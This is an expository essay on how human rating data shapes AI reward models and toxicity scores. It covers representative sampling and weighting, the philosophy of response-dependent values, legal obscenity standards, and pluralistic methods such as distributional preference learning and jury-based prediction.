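Zhang and colleagues tested this using an AI rater that always chose the more traditional reply, then trained a small Llama model on its choices. When the rater chose between PRISM's original replies, the trained model gave a more traditional answer than the untrained one 56% of the time, barely above chance. With the more varied replies, the figure was 81%. The rater was the same in both cases, so even a perfectly representative group of people could produce a dataset that misses many of their preferences if the replies they choose between are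 too similar.

### Can weighting repair an unbalanced pool?

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by counting some people's answers more than others'. The raters for one Google chatbot included too many people aged 25 to 34. The paper about it, *LaMDA* (2022), suggests "some type of statistical estimation" as one way to make raters more representative.

Suppose a text offends 60% of group A and 20% of group B. The target population is half A and half B, but the pool is 20% A and 80% B. The pool reports

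0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

while the population would report

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The error is the gap in the pool's make-up multiplied by the gap in opinion between the groups, or 0.3 × 40 = 12 percentage points. An unbalanced pool therefore causes little error when the groups nearly agree. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a gap of six points between two age groups. With a gap that size, replacing 30% of a pool with people from the other group would change the result by less than two points.

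To correct the 28%, the developer weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Each rater from A then counts as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 people, and each rater from B as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. In a pool of 100, 12 of the 20 raters from A object, and so do 16 of the 80 from B. The weighted total is 12 × 2.5 + 16 × 0.625 = 40 out of 100, which matches the 40% of the population who object.

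Weighting makes the result more sensitive to chance, because it relies heavily on a few people. If only ten raters judge each comment, two of them from A, one person in A can change the weighted result by 25 points. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for a single comment:

| Raters per comment | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 6 points |

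Weighting doesn't improve the label for a single comment with ten raters. It can still help a model that learns from thousands of comments, because chance errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset but a consistent bias doesn't.

Weights can't help if a group is missing. If the pool contains nobody from A, the developer knows only that 20% of B objects. The share of the population that objects could be anything from 10%, if nobody in A objects, to 60%, if everybody in A does. People who speak no English are missing from both PRISM and Community Alignment.

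A less obvious failure occurs when the recruits differ from the rest of their group. Suppose the members of A who are willing to rate abusive comments are unusually hard to offend, and only 40% of them object, compared with 60% of the whole group. The weighted result is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%, and hiring more such people would not change it.

Balancing a pool by demographics has the same weakness. Community Alignment's balanced French pool had 225 people, of whom roughly 39 (about 17%) were over 55. These older raters knew enough English to follow the instructions and had the patience to learn the software. Other older people in France may react differently. Demographics predict individual reactions poorly, so matching the pool on age and gender does little to rule this out.

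### Does changing the raters change the model?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. They then trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group.

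Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic replies than those trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and on Black raters' feedback was similar.

These scores came from an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, so they depend on how it rates emotional awareness. Black and conservative raters had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White and liberal raters did. If GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to that of White and liberal raters, models trained on other people's ratings would score lower even if they had learned those people's standards perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model, but weaker evidence about which raters make it better.

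How the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference than who gave them:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each reply | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | 14.6 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies, so the last method must have discarded most of the data, which could explain much of its poor result. The amount of data doesn't so easily explain why averages beat single ratings, because both methods leave one label per reply. An average keeps some information about a dissenting rater, whose view would otherwise be missing from the data, as if the developer had never hired them.

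### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Researchers can also start with a finished model and look for the people it resembles. Santurkar and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built a test called OpinionQA from Pew Research Center polls of Americans and used it to compare language models' answers with those of 60 groups.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the test to seven publicly available reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to a poll question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population that had voted. For each question, the match with a real group is

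match = 1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages / largest possible distance)

and the final figure is the average over all questions. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they largely agreed on which groups they matched best. These were people in the American South and people with less formal education. People with strong political ideologies were among the worst matched.

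This result is surprising if reward models reflect the views of their raters, who are often highly educated. The measure itself could be part of the explanation. Suppose a reward model scores both answers to a yes-or-no question equally, which counts as a 50–50 vote. Its match is 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45 and 0.60 with a group that splits 90–10. A model that scored all answers equally would therefore appear to match the most divided groups best, and people with strong ideologies would look badly represented. Testing such a hypothetical model would show how much of the ranking comes from this effect.

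*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reward models with visitors to the website EloEverything. More than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, such as bike lanes and sliced bread. Each reward model scored the same things as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever.

The correlation between a model's ranking and the human ranking averaged 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. At that level, the two rankings put about 64% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 77% of pairs, so developers can't treat them as interchangeable.

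The most troubling difference was over "Black people", which the website's visitors ranked around 200th out of more than 7,000 entries and the models ranked around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that minority groups appear in harmlessness training data mostly in replies that raters rejected as abusive, so a model may learn to give lower scores to mentions of these groups. In that case, even a representative group of raters who all objected to racism could produce a model with the same fault.

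EloEverything's visitors aren't a representative sample either, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. Christian and colleagues also found that reward models built on the same language model tended to give similar scores, even after accounting for their performance on a standard test. So some of a reward model's apparent opinions come from the text used to train its underlying language model, before any rater was involved.

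### Rival target populations

All these comparisons assume that the developer has decided whom the raters should represent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists several possible groups but doesn't claim to have chosen the right one. InstructGPT learned from its contractors' preferences, instructions by OpenAI's staff, and customers' requests. Those customers had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

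Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a notice telling tenants from one migrant community to stop cooking food with a strong smell. The chatbot could write a blunt notice or a tactful one addressed to the whole building. Different populations might well disagree about whether the blunt notice is acceptable:

| Target population | Best reason to ask them | Imagined share who accept the blunt notice |
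|---|---|---|
| Users (landlords who ask for such notices) | They asked for the text and know what they need it for | 80% |
| People spoken about (the tenants) | They bear the harm and know best what demeans them | 15% |
| Citizens of the country | They live under the same laws and can hold whoever makes the rules to account | 55% |
| Humanity | One chatbot may serve the whole world, and its effects cross borders | 35% |

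With a perfect sample of each, two populations would approve the notice and two would reject it.

"Users" can mean the companies that build products on a chatbot or the people who type into it. The InstructGPT paper notes that a company may want people to spend as long as possible on its website, which may not be what those people want. Sampling only existing users also leaves out anyone who tried the chatbot, found it offensive and stopped using it.

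OpenAI's researchers partly sided with the people a text is about. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) argues that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, although the raters who answered its survey were more likely to be White and American. The InstructGPT paper goes further and suggests giving a minority's views extra weight when a text particularly affects that minority. But someone still has to decide whom a text affects. A notice about cooking smells, for example, also affects the neighbours. The ModelCitizens study also found that members of a targeted group often disagree with each other.

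Citizenship gives a clearer boundary, but a country's citizens don't necessarily share an answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Either year can be right, depending on what the speaker means by "Malaysia".

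They also cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split 49% to 48% between keeping the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and treating all races and religions equally. Among young Malays, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A single score for "Malaysians" would be close to 50% and would not reflect the views of either group.

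In their own experiment, 20 Malaysians judged replies to questions about local issues, with three people assigned to each question. For 79% of the questions, a majority accepted more than one of the three replies. This is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted more than one reply for about 81% of the questions. The experiment does show that asking people only for their favourite reply can hide how many they would accept.

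Humanity is the hardest population to sample, because there is no list of everyone to draw from and many people have never used a chatbot. For everyday requests, the choice between one country and the whole world may matter less than it seems, since people in the five countries in the Meta survey had such similar preferences. The survey gives much less reason to expect similar preferences about blasphemy or abortion, because its prompts were mostly about things like travel plans and wedding toasts.

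A developer can use different populations for different questions. Landlords are the right people to ask whether the notice is clear, and tenants whether it is insulting. But if the clearest version is also the most insulting, asking both groups won't settle which version the chatbot should write.

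## Would a typical reaction show what is wrong to say?

Suppose a developer could measure people's reactions perfectly, with a flawless sample of the right population and all the necessary context, and found that 80% of people would take offence at a certain joke. That finding would only describe how the audience reacts. A website that deletes every comment above a certain offensiveness score also relies on the moral claim that people ought not to post what most readers would find offensive.

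If being offensive were just a matter of provoking certain reactions, there would be a smaller gap between how people typically react to a remark and whether it is wrong to say. Several philosophers have defended theories of value of roughly this kind.

### Values that depend on reactions

On a common account of colour, a tomato is red if it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. It is still red under a blue lamp, because it would still look red to them in daylight. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. On a similar account of offensiveness, a remark is offensive if normal people in normal conditions would take offence at it.

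If this is right, people's reactions make a remark offensive and aren't just evidence that it is. That is quite plausible for manners. Countries differ over whether it is rude to call a stranger by their first name, and someone who knew exactly how people in one country react to it would have nothing more to learn about whether it is rude there.

A great deal then depends on what "normal" means, and the best-known theories ask for much more than a typical person.

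In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The onlookers laugh at both men until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. A survey of the onlookers would not have detected the leather or the iron. Hume took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of critics with sound sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. He thought such critics were rare.

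In a 1952 article, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. No real person could be this observer, who knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, favours nobody, has no feelings about particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

David Lewis stayed closer to real people in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), where something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. To value something, in his account, is to want to want it, so a thoughtful addict may desire a drug without valuing it. Similarly, someone may enjoy a chatbot's flattery but wish they didn't, and their choice between two replies shows only the enjoyment. Lewis accepted that different people might value different things even after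 full reflection.

| | Whose reaction counts | In what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Practised critics without prejudice | Close attention, after much comparison |
| Firth | An imaginary impartial observer | Every relevant fact vividly in mind |
| Lewis | People like us | After imagining the thing as fully as possible |
| Rating data | People who took the job | Paid work, often with little context |

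### From ratings to norms

An argument that starts from ratings and ends with a rule about speech therefore needs several steps:

1. Most people would take offence at this text.
2. Most people are normal, and they would be reacting in normal conditions.
3. A text is offensive if normal people in normal conditions would take offence at it.
4. People ought not to say offensive things.
5. So people ought not to say this.

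The parallel argument for a chatbot starts from "most people prefer this reply" and concludes that the chatbot ought to give it.

Perfect measurement establishes only the first premise. Someone could reject the third premise's definition of "offensive" and hold instead that a remark is offensive if it deserves to cause offence, whether or not it does. But the argument has problems even if the definition is correct.

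### A prejudiced majority

"Normal" can mean common, or it can mean sound, as in "normal eyesight". The difference hardly matters for colour, because most people see well, but it matters a great deal for prejudice. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that in some parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of the Roma. Suppose a Roma family announces on a town's forum that they have bought a house on the main square, and 70% of readers take offence. The announcement is offensive if "normal" means common, but if it means unprejudiced, the 70% doesn't settle the question.

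The Roma example comes from a critique of Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgments about short descriptions, such as "helping a friend" (good) and "helping a friend spread fake news" (bad). Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021), and it matched people's verdicts on 92.8% of new examples. Talat and colleagues object that such a model treats the average judgment as the correct one. They contrast morality with a contest to guess an ox's weight, where the average guess was very close. Anyone can check the weight of an ox, and people's mistakes about it tend to cancel out.

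Even if moral questions have right answers, a crowd finds them only if its members are more often right than wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic in 1785. If each person independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding more raters will make it even less likely to be right.

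A test of Delphi for shared prejudice combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of all the statements, but roughly 6% of those about socioeconomic groups, such as poor and homeless people. Changing "have" to "should have" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%, so some of the errors may have described how the world treats people. After further training on extra judgments, many of them about social identity, the model's answers contradicted 0.7% of the original statements.

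*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained on ordinary people's judgments also needs principles of justice to correct it. The paper credits this combination to the philosopher John Rawls and describes his 1951 "decision procedure for ethics" as a forerunner of Delphi. But Rawls's procedure started from the considered judgments of competent judges, who were informed, reasonable and sympathetic, had looked into the case carefully, and had nothing to gain or fear from their verdict. These judges are closer to Hume's panel of critics than to the crowd that supplied Delphi's 1.7 million labels.

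A developer who wants to exclude prejudiced reactions has to decide which ones are prejudiced, but the ratings were supposed to make such moral decisions unnecessary. Firth tried to avoid this circularity by describing the ideal observer without moral terms. A developer could apply his requirements of consistency and impartiality by showing readers the same announcement from a family that isn't Roma. If readers welcome this version, they were reacting to the family's ethnicity. But the test doesn't show that ethnicity is irrelevant, so someone still has to judge whether it is.

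### The average person in court

American law has used a standard based on typical reactions for decades. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the case of a man who had mailed out unsolicited advertisements for sexually explicit books, the Supreme Court set a three-part test for obscenity. A work is obscene only if:

- "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex;
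- it depicts sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way; and
- as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The average person's reaction is therefore necessary for a ban but not sufficient. Even if a community detests a novel, the state can't ban it as obscene if it has serious value. The Court also let juries apply local standards, reasoning that people in Maine or Mississippi needn't accept what people in Las Vegas tolerate. Local standards are harder to apply to a comment that people can read everywhere, since someone must first choose which community's standards to use.

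Later cases further limited the role of community standards. In 1974, the Court reversed the conviction of a Georgia cinema manager who had shown *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film, ruling that no jury could properly find the film patently offensive. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), it held that jurors should judge whether a work has serious value by asking whether a reasonable person would find such value in it, not by applying community standards, because a work's value doesn't depend on its local popularity.

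The Court was treating "reasonable" as different from "average", and ordinary people seem to do the same. In "How People Judge What Is Reasonable" (2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked separate groups about the average, ideal or reasonable amount of various things. The reasonable amount tended to lie between the other two. For example, if people think the average person checks their phone 80 times a day and that 20 would be ideal, they might call 40 reasonable.

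If this also holds for taking offence, a perfect measure of the average reaction would supply only half of what people mean by a reasonable one. The other half is how people think they ought to react, which rating tasks rarely ask. (Tobia's results concern how people use the word, and courts could have good reasons to use it differently.)

### Judging features and judging violations

Hume warned that even a good critic needs "a perfect serenity of mind" and proper attention to the work. A rater who is paid by the text and has spent three hours reading abuse is unlikely to have either. Hurried reactions may be good enough for predicting what visitors who skim a page will dislike, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a commenter did anything wrong.

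The wording of the question matters too. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rules: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 photographs or comments and had two groups of 20 people judge every one. One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, while the other read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

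People found fewer violations when asked about the rule directly, although the two methods should logically give the same result, because an item breaks the rule if it has any of the features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Telling the first group what the judgments were about, for example that meals should be "healthy and wholesome", didn't remove the difference.

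The researchers suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when judging violations because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm somebody. This fits the results, but carelessness could explain part of them. People in the first group answered three questions per item, and a single "yes" counted as a violation. If 5% of answers were accidental yeses, an item with none of the features would count as a violation about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single question about the rule. That would be enough to produce the smaller gaps, but the larger ones would need an error rate of roughly 10%.

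Models trained on the feature labels were harsher than people. Using these labels instead of direct verdicts reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. Balagopalan and colleagues cite Perspective as a system that uses feature labels to enforce rules. Their recommendation, in effect a practical version of Hume's advice, is to collect verdicts about the rule itself under carefully designed conditions.

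A related distinction is between asking for a rater's opinion and asking them to apply somebody else's rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first kind of labelling descriptive and the second prescriptive. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

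| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Only a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The people given only a short definition seem to have relied on their own opinions, since they disagreed about much the same tweets as the people asked for their feelings. According to Röttger and colleagues, many datasets similarly neither survey people's opinions properly nor apply one rule consistently.

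High agreement under detailed guidelines shows that raters can follow the guidelines, but not that the guidelines are right. If the guidelines defined every mention of pigeons as hateful, agreement might still be close to 100%. Written guidelines have the advantage that outsiders can read them and object. Objecting to a particular label is harder because, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes, most datasets don't record which guideline the rater relied on.

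Balagopalan and colleagues argue that even a rater with detailed guidelines is only describing a text, unless the question is whether it breaks a rule. There are at least four different things to ask about the same post:

| Question | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|
| Do you find this post hateful? | The rater's own reaction |
| Does it meet this definition of hate speech? | How the rater applies a definition |
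| Does it break the forum's rule? | Whether the rater would find its author at fault |
| Should the forum have this rule? | The rater's view of the norm itself |

### From "people dislike it" to "nobody should say it"

It can be right to say something that everyone hates hearing, even if their reaction is neither prejudiced nor hasty. Suppose a treasurer tells a congregation that its beloved priest has been stealing from the charity fund. Nearly everyone is hurt and angry, but the treasurer was right to tell them because they needed to know.

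In *Offense to Others* (1985), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed weighing the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct in such cases. Seriousness depends on how strong and lasting the offence is, how many people would feel it, how easily they could avoid it, and whether they willingly took the risk. Reasonableness depends on factors including the conduct's importance to the speaker, its value to society, whether another time or place would have done as well, and whether the motive was spite. Perspective's score estimates only one of these factors, how many people would object.

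Delphi's makers and critics disagree about whether a model can report moral opinions without endorsing them. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that it can't, because a moral judgment is by its nature a claim about how things ought to be. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, reply that the World Values Survey has published people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They add that claiming everybody should follow the most common opinion would require further arguments, which they don't offer.

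The reply is right about surveys, which show that, say, 64% of respondents consider something wrong. But Delphi's output is only "it's wrong", so readers can't see that it is a prediction about American crowdworkers, or how divided they were. Jiang and colleagues warned people not to use Delphi for moral advice, but they also used it to pick the most "morally positive" sentences for machine-written stories, so the common opinion determined what the machine would write.

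The critics also argue that conflicting judgments can't form a coherent ethical system. Jiang and colleagues are more convincing on this point, because moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and revise both the intuitions and their principles until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. The team acknowledges, though, that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts this way. It learns the statistically dominant answers.

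Tests of newer systems often have the same limitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether a model's answers match human judgments.

### Violations of an audience's norms

Some researchers want to build norms into the definition of toxicity. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, propose that a message is toxic if its audience perceives it as breaking a norm and feels stress as a result. They give each reader a score from 0 to 1 for the perceived violation, v, and another for the stress, s. One way to combine them is

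toxicity = v × s

which is zero if either is missing. An obscene insult in Chinese isn't toxic to someone who can't read Chinese. A doctor who recommends a biopsy may cause a stress of 0.9, but the patient sees no broken norm, so the toxicity is 0. That is an improvement on a score based only on how much people dislike hearing something.

The treasurer's announcement is harder for the formula to handle. If members of the congregation think that nobody should speak about their priest in this way, v and s might both be 0.9, for a toxicity of 0.81. The Roma family's announcement could score just as high. The formula can also give too low a score. Someone who has come to see daily insults as normal may suffer from them without perceiving a violation, and the toxicity is then 0.

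Berezin and colleagues largely accept this. They describe their framework as a measure of "social interpretation, not metaphysical moral truth", and say that a platform must decide separately whether to remove anything. They also require developers to state whose reactions they are estimating and how much each person counts. Suppose a remark's toxicity is 0.8 for its target and 0.05 for each of nine onlookers. The average is 0.125 with equal weights and 0.425 if the target counts for half, and no measurement can show which weights are right.

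### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should aim to follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than to satisfy people's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these norms, they argue, and preferences would still be useful as data.

This explains why the doctor should recommend the biopsy. Being frank about risks is part of a doctor's job, even when patients dislike it. For the same reason, a sentence can be fine from one system and wrong from another. A chatbot that writes stand-up comedy can joke about a funeral, but one that helps people arrange funerals shouldn't.

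Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise developers for confusing judgments about a particular norm with people's overall preferences. For example, a rater comparing two medical replies may judge the frank one more honest but like the comforting one better. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgment would blend them, as one reward model did with ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

A fair agreement is hard to reach because real negotiations favour people with time, money and lawyers. Tenants, for example, may have little influence over the norms for a landlord's chatbot. A developer could instead ask what everyone would agree to under fair conditions, but nobody can observe that agreement, so it would have to be worked out by argument, much like the verdict of Firth's ideal observer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda, not a decisive argument for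 any one thesis.

### The democratic case for ordinary reactions

The best reason to keep consulting ordinary people is that someone has to write the rules. Röttger and colleagues mention that outsiders saw Facebook's 300 pages of moderation guidelines in 2021 only because a whistleblower shared them. Few of the people whose posts those guidelines governed had helped write them. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that if scientists choose the moral principles for a model, their own values strongly influence it, and that learning from many people's judgments of familiar situations reduces that influence.

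Experts also have little special authority over manners. If nearly all the members of a football forum use an insult as a greeting, a linguist or an ethicist would be wrong to tell them it is rude. In the DICES data, safety experts often called a conversation unsafe when most raters called it safe. Some of these conversations may have contained dangers that only an expert would notice, such as false medical advice. But where the experts and raters disagreed only about whether a joke was in poor taste, it is hard to see why the experts' opinion should prevail.

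Talat and colleagues answer that learning norms from ratings is "populism without democracy", because it appeals to what most people think but gives them no chance to take part. Voters usually know what the vote will decide, can listen to the other side, and can help to reverse the decision at the next election, whereas raters see one text after another, may never find out what the finished model does, and cannot contest it. Changes in moral opinion, such as the growing acceptance of gay people, have come about through open disagreement, which averaging the ratings hides.

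Democracies also let people support norms that don't match their own tastes. A devout woman may find jokes about her religion deeply hurtful and still vote for a rule that permits them, because she wants the same freedom to criticise other people's beliefs. If she rated such a joke, her rating would show that it hurt her but not that she supports allowing it.

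## What can be learned in place of one typical reaction?

Researchers have proposed many changes to the practice of turning a text's ratings into one score. These range from small corrections that keep the single score to methods that give each user a different one. A developer using any of them still has to decide whose reactions count and how much.

### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

The mildest change deals with how people use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps an ordinary reward model and adds two numbers for each rater:

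predicted rating = slope × reward + baseline

The baseline is the rating a person gives to a reply with a reward of zero. The slope is how many points they add for each extra unit of reward. The method needs numerical ratings and a stable ID for each rater.

A few ratings per person would give unreliable estimates, so Raj pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters. The weight on a person's own estimate is

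weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + variance due to chance)

Suppose the average baseline is 60, the variance between raters is 100, and one rater's baseline, estimated from a few scores, is 80. If the chance variance of that estimate is 300, its weight is 100/(100 + 300) = 0.25 and the corrected baseline is 65. Twelve times as many ratings would cut the chance variance to 25, which would raise the weight to 0.8 and the corrected baseline to 76.

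On PRISM's hundred-point scale, predictions that treated all raters alike had a typical error of 25.5 points, and the personal corrections reduced it to 23.3. Most of the gain seems to come from the baselines, since much of it remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores.

The corrections didn't help predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Accuracy was 68.3% with or without them, because multiplying by a positive slope and adding a baseline never changes the order of the replies. In the earlier example of three raters, the corrections would reconcile Ana's ratings with those of Ben, who was only harsher, but not with those of Carl, who ranked the posts in the opposite order.

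A forum that hides comments rated above 80 for offensiveness would still have to decide whose ratings to use. It would also have to decide whether someone who gives high ratings to everything just tends to use the top of the scale or is really more upset than other people. Correcting for a rater's harshness adjusts the ratings in the same way in both cases.

### Predicting the spread of reactions

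Another small change is to keep one score per reply but train the reward model to give divisive pairs a smaller gap between their scores. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model vote ten times on each pair of replies in the training data. They converted the votes into a margin, from 0 for a 5–5 split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and subtracted it from the score gap during training, so the reward model had to score two replies further apart when the vote was unanimous.

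In a test of this, three people guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each reply in 150 pairs. The correlation between their guesses and the model's predictions rose modestly, from 0.57 to 0.63, for prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer.

Distributional preference learning goes further and predicts a range of values for each reply. In the simpler of two versions that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested, each reply gets a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that reply A beats reply B is

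P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, A wins only 59% of the time.

The second version is more flexible. It divides the scale into evenly spaced values and gives each reply a probability for every value, so it can represent a reply that half of people love and half hate.

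Both versions learn from ordinary anonymous comparisons, which keeps data costs low. But a single pair that splits 50–50 is compatible with any amount of spread, so the model has to infer the spread from how similar replies fare against other replies.

The researchers tested both on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without telling the models which label was which. They calculated what share of the variation in value the text explained:

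r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a reply)

For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The low r² for the mixture is a sign that something missing from the text affected people's choices.

Detecting the problem didn't fix it, though. The next table shows how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak above a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful reply to a harmless prompt:

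| Model trained on the mixture | Prefers harmful answer | Picks more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Flexible version, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Flexible version, ranked by lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the mean made the models more vulnerable than the single score did. The improvement came from ranking each reply cautiously, by the bottom 1% of its predicted values. This caution makes sense for requests such as bomb-making instructions, where one bad outcome matters more than many satisfied users. If applied to every request, it would steer a chatbot away from any reply that a small minority hates, including a correct answer about evolution.

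### Choosing a jury

A predicted distribution shows how many people would object but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) predicts each rater's reaction separately and lets the developer choose a panel.

They trained their model on the comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected. The model combines the text, the rater's ID, and traits such as gender, race and politics. A moderator describes who should fill the 12 seats of a jury. The software then draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

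Suppose a post on a town's forum calls cyclists "pests in Lycra". On the dataset's scale from 0 to 4, the model predicts an average toxicity rating of 0.7 from drivers and 2.2 from cyclists, and the forum treats anything above 1 as toxic. A jury of ten drivers and two cyclists gives

(10 × 0.7 + 2 × 2.2) / 12 = 0.95

and the post stays. Giving one driver's seat to a cyclist raises the average to 1.08, and the post goes. The software can search for the smallest change of this kind that would reverse a verdict, so a moderator can see how much depends on the choice of jurors.

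For new comments, a model that made one prediction for everybody missed each rater's actual rating by an average of 0.90 points. Adding the raters' traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their IDs reduced it to 0.61. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the model's error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, and these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore affects verdicts, but this result doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. The share of non-binary people was 31.5 times that in the original pool, so the predicted opinions of a few raters must have been weighted heavily.

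Jury Learning also depends on having past ratings from the jurors. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested their own version of it on five datasets. It was often second best, but it did much worse on the toxicity comments. This may be because the overlap in raters between training and test data was only 40% for that dataset, compared with at least 85% for the others.

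### A reward model for each group or person

Juries still produce one verdict for everyone. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time could instead use a reward model suited to that person, or to people with similar tastes.

Clustering raters is a compromise between training one model for everybody and one for each user. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 raters of text summaries into two clusters by their past choices. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, while separate models for the two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three did barely better than chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much clustering could help a good reward model.

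The most careful recent test of individual models is also discouraging. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's reward into two parts:

reward for a user = shared reward + personal adjustment

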